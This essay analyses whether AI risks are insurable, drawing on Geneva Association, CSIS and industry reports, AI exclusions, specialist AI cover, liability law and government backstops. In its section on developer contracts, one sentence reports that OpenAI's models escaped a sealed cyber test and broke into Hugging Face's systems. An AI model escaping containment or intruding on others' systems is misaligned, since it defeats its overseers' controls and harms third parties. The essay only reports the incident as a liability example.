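Eling, Nuessle and Staubli give the rarity of losses as one reason driverless cars could be harder to insure, but rarity alone doesn't make a risk uninsurable. Insurers cover satellite launches, where there are few cases to learn from and one failure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which may strike a given city once in several generations. The paper's verdict on loss exposure is probably the weakest of its eight.

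It seems to matter more whether insurers and reinsurers can raise enough capital to cover the loss and whether they can estimate its probability. A satellite has a known value, and past launches give some idea of the failure rate. For hurricanes, insurers can use long weather records and physical models of storms. They could comfortably cover a fleet-wide software failure of $50 million, but they would have difficulty estimating its probability, which the example simply assumed was 1%.

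A small change in that assumption can change the premium a lot. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, the 1-in-200-year loss no longer includes a failure, and the same calculation gives a premium of about $70 per car instead of $595. This is partly because the 1-in-200 rule leaves out rarer losses. But a failure would still cause a $50 million loss, and an insurer that charged $70 would hold almost no capital against it.

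Gen Re uses two urns to explain the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In the first, which represents risk, exactly one of 20 marbles is amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and anyone can work out a fair price for a bet on it. In the second, which represents uncertainty, the 20 marbles are an unknown mix of amber and blue. Gen Re treats a major failure of a shared AI model as uncertainty because no such event has yet happened at scale. Any number a pricing model produces for it therefore comes from an assumption.

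Gen Re proposes limiting the loss in the contract. If the insurer in its example pays at most $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source, the coding-assistant attack costs it $400 million instead of $8 billion, however likely the attack was. The $400 million is 267% of a year's premium. Ordinary claims add another 33%, for a total of 300%, about the level at which many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying.

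This is a good reply to the claim that the maximum loss has no bound. Even if the total harm is unbounded, an insurer's share is limited as long as its policies state a limit. But the calculation requires the insurer to know which customers depend on which providers. If it has missed a shared provider, it can only bound its loss at $1 billion, the total if all 10,000 policies paid $100,000 each.

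The customers bear the rest. A firm that loses $2 million in the attack would receive $100,000 from its policy, or 5% of its loss.

Leung and colleagues say that a serious failure at a model provider would count against their view if it caused losses at many insured firms without much disruption to the insurance market.

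## Can liability for harm done by AI be insured?

Eling, Nuessle and Staubli say little about liability. They want the law to make clear who pays when a driverless car crashes, and they expect manufacturers to need new cover. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed, plus legal costs. An insurer therefore has to predict both how often AI will do harm and how often a court will make the policyholder pay.

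In *How insurance can mitigate AI risks* (Brookings, 2019), Eling wrote that existing liability policies already covered AI liability, though most did not mention AI. He also warned that AI losses might not be independent and could cross borders quickly, and he considered existential risk outside the scope of private insurers. On this account, AI liability was covered largely because insurers had not excluded it. Many US insurers are now preparing to exclude it.

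### The 2025 assessment of generative AI

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The report covers a firm's own losses as well as its liability to others. Jia, Eling and Wang call their verdicts subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

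| Criterion | Main difficulty with generative AI | Among the three worst? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty code or a long-running error could disrupt many firms | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation or a regulatory fine can be very costly | Yes |
| Loss exposure | Little data so far, though losses should become frequent enough in the medium term | No |
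| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check a customer's AI or its safeguards | Yes |
| Premium | Uncertainty raises the price, which small firms may not afford | No |
| Cover limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may offend social norms | No |
| Legal restrictions | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

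*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relies on this assessment but is inconsistent about which three criteria were graded worst. Its opening judgments include loss frequency among them, while its later analysis includes average loss instead. The later version is right, because the Geneva Association's own summary, also by Jia and colleagues, singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS also reports that one criterion received the mildest grade. This was probably loss exposure, given the losses that Jia and colleagues expect.

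CSIS argues that the average loss is unstable and lists four examples: a CAD 812 loss for Air Canada over its chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. That seems wrong for at least two, since criminals deceived Arup on purpose and the Anthropic case was about copyright. An insurer would price fraud, defamation and copyright separately, and losses in each category should vary less than they do across the four examples. The list therefore exaggerates a reasonable concern about the average loss.

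Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, meaning systems that predict or classify, relatively insurable, and think it does fairly well on randomness, maximum loss, legal clarity and social acceptance. This is hard to square with the eight verdicts of "problematic" in the 2022 paper, which was mostly about traditional AI, especially since Eling worked on both. Most likely, the two papers were written with different uses in mind. A model that forecasts a shop's stock can be wrong without hurting anyone, while a driverless car that misjudges a junction can kill. A verdict on AI is therefore of little use to an insurer unless it specifies the use.

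The two assessments also differ on why loss exposure is a problem. In 2022 the concern was that accidents would become too rare, and in 2025 it was that too few had happened yet. For liability, the 2025 concern is already becoming less serious. According to Carrier Management (2026), a study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. This growth raises the cost of claims, but it also gives actuaries more data.

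### Who wants the cover?

The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Respondents did not have to buy the cover they said they would pay for, and fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said they would pay that much extra.

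Demand was highest among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered a severe failure. Jia and colleagues read this as a possible sign of adverse selection. But heavy users of anything tend to want more insurance for it, as taxi firms do for cars. This is adverse selection only if the insurer can't observe the heavier use and charge for it. An insurer can ask how often staff use a model, but finding out whether anyone checks the output is much harder.

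More than 60% of medium and large firms believed they already had cover for these risks. Many may be relying on policies that do not mention AI.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Silent AI cover suits customers until there is a large claim. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and may dispute that the policy covers it. CSIS cites a July 2026 report that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist provider of AI insurance, wrote the report with co-authors from insurers and AI developers.

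*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when standard policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI.

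An AI exclusion can apply even when the link to AI is slight. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed a wider clause, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. This would often hurt the plaintiff too, because an uninsured defendant may be unable to pay.

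Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a single AI error can produce thousands of claims under one policy. Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes thousands of defective units before anyone notices. The standard exclusion might not apply to this case. It defines generative AI as a trained system able to create content or responses, and lawyers could dispute whether a pass signal is a response. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from a broad exclusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

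The number of firms that have lost cover is unknown. The news outlet The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. These records are regulatory filings, and one insurer filing one form in every state could account for dozens of them, so the count does not support the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

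Once an exclusion is in force, an insurer may attach it to a policy, but it doesn't have to. AIG filed for one and said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought the extent would stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. She also saw reasons for insurers to hold back, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive when nearly every business uses AI.

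Lam defends exclusions by arguing that without them underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. This is plausible, because an insurer that can exclude a risk it doesn't understand can keep selling cover for other risks, such as fires and falls.

CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table, adapted from the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy. The table lists about 80% of the 112 combinations as excluded. This overstates the gap in coverage, because an employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall, and a firm needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. The Aon analysis also dates from 2023, before the standard exclusions existed, so it can't show their effect.

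### What insurers will cover expressly

Insurance that explicitly covers AI exists, and its design shows which of Berliner's criteria worry insurers. AI failures are hard to predict, so for its aiSure policies Munich Re measures them. It evaluates the model, agrees on a target error rate with the customer, and pays if the model's error rate exceeds the target. The customer can claim for its own financial loss without waiting for someone to sue.

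AIUC concentrates on information asymmetry. It sells cover only to firms certified under a safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check the system every quarter. AXA XL, a commercial insurer, avoids much of the same problem by choosing its customers. Its generative AI extension to cyber policies covers firms that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use outside services such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

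Other products cover AI errors through more familiar forms of insurance. Armilla, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers damages and legal costs from errors, invented facts and regulatory violations. The insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. But Rosanes found no admitted product (one sold through the ordinary state-regulated market) that replaces the cover that the exclusions remove.

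Insurers handle the maximum possible loss by keeping cover limits low. CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The higher figure is one-thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would have paid at most a fifth of that settlement.

The cover limits criterion is clearly not met for developers of large models. It is met for a firm whose chatbot promises a customer the wrong refund, because the firm needs far less than $25 million in cover. Firms between these extremes may be worse off than they realise, because their contracts limit what they can recover from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A clinic that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year and owes an injured patient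 $2 million could recover at most $20,000 from it. Developers promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but usually not against claims for injury or discrimination.

Contracts also can't settle what a developer owes to people or companies it has no contract with. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed cyber test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. In a case like this, the law decides who pays, so a liability insurer needs to know how the law assigns liability.

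### Does clearer law help?

According to Jia and colleagues, Li and Faure's legal study *The Insurability of AI-related Risks* (2025) argues that new laws can make AI easier to insure. These laws can define AI, presume that a defect existed or caused the harm, and impose duties that reduce adverse selection and moral hazard. Jia and colleagues add that some recent AI regulations may instead create new difficulties.

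Suppose AI made by an insurer's customers injures 100 people a year, causing each $100,000 in losses. If victims must prove what went wrong inside the model, perhaps 10 win and the insurer pays $1 million. If courts presume a defect, perhaps 60 win and it pays $6 million. While nobody knows which rule the courts will apply, the insurer must charge for the chance of paying $6 million and hold capital in case its guess is wrong. A statute that adopts the presumption removes this uncertainty but fixes expected claims at $6 million. The risk becomes easier to price, but customers may find the insurance harder to afford.

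The EU made part of this change in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software and AI systems as products. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. Victims brought few cases under that version and won fewer. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in July 2025. European insurers therefore have a clearer definition of a product but still face different national rules on negligence.

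British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so a person injured by it must prove negligence. The exception, according to CSIS, is a car in self-driving mode, for which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer strictly liable. This is close to the clear rule that Eling, Nuessle and Staubli wanted.

### Which repair fits which criterion?

| Proposed repair | Criteria it addresses | Main weakness |
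|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Information asymmetry | Developers may look for a lenient auditor |
| Shared incident database | Loss exposure, average loss | It will hold few of the rare, very large failures |
| Clearer liability rules | Legal restrictions, premium | They may increase expected claims |
| Government backstop | Maximum possible loss, cover limits | Firms have less reason to prevent the largest losses |

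CSIS regards information asymmetry as the most fundamental failure and wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. Firms take part voluntarily, and verification carries some weight as evidence in court. The idea comes from the nonprofit Fathom, which also funded the CSIS paper.

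Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that the state licenses the verifiers, that they may not own shares in the firms they verify, and that an insurer relying on a verification still has its own money at risk. The last point is the strongest, because a licensed verifier may still want repeat business, but an insurer that has lost money on lenient verifications can refuse to accept them.

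People who otherwise disagree support the proposed incident database. CSIS would model it on the US aviation system, in which pilots report near misses and receive anonymity and some protection from enforcement. AIUC and its co-authors want something similar, as do Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers make good regulators but want standardised data collection to be mandatory. A database would soon show how often chatbots give customers false information. It would be much less useful for estimating the risk that a shared foundation model fails, for the same reason that Waymo's mileage is of little use for estimating the risk of a fleet-wide crash.

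For that kind of loss, CSIS proposes a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers US nuclear plants in layers. AIUC and its co-authors sketch a version for AI in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry-financed fund would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions. If that fund held $20 billion, the government would pay the remaining $9.5 billion of a $30 billion loss.

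A developer that knows the government will pay everything above $20.5 billion has less reason to spend money on preventing a $30 billion loss, even in years when nothing happens. CSIS is therefore too generous in saying that the backstop would cost nothing if it never triggered. Charging the industry for the guarantee would help, particularly if safer developers paid less. The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

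### Should insurance be compulsory?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The case for this is strongest for firms that could do more harm than they could pay for. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance a year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. A safety measure that costs $200,000 and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500,000 a year but the start-up's expected loss by only $25,000, so the start-up won't buy it.

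Now suppose the law requires $100 million of cover. If the insurer can verify the safety measure, it can reduce the premium by about $500,000, so the start-up gains by spending $200,000 on the measure. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same with or without the measure. The start-up then has no financial reason to adopt it, and no longer fears losing its own $5 million. This is the moral hazard objection, and it is correct in this case. Compulsory insurance would still compensate the victims, but it would make harm slightly more likely.

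The evidence on whether insurers verify how policyholders behave is mixed. Monitoring worked for the drivers Jin and Vasserman studied. But CSIS reports Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. AI is more like the cyber case, because an insurer can't use a plug-in device to monitor how a hospital uses a model, as it can with a driver's car.

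The other obstacle is capacity, the amount of cover insurers are willing to sell. If the law required a developer to carry $1 billion of cover but insurers would sell only $300 million, the requirement would amount to a ban. The law could let developers fill the gap through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that a company funds to cover its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this option. A captive sets money aside for victims, but unless it passes some of the risk to reinsurers, no outsider has a financial reason to check how safe the developer's models are.
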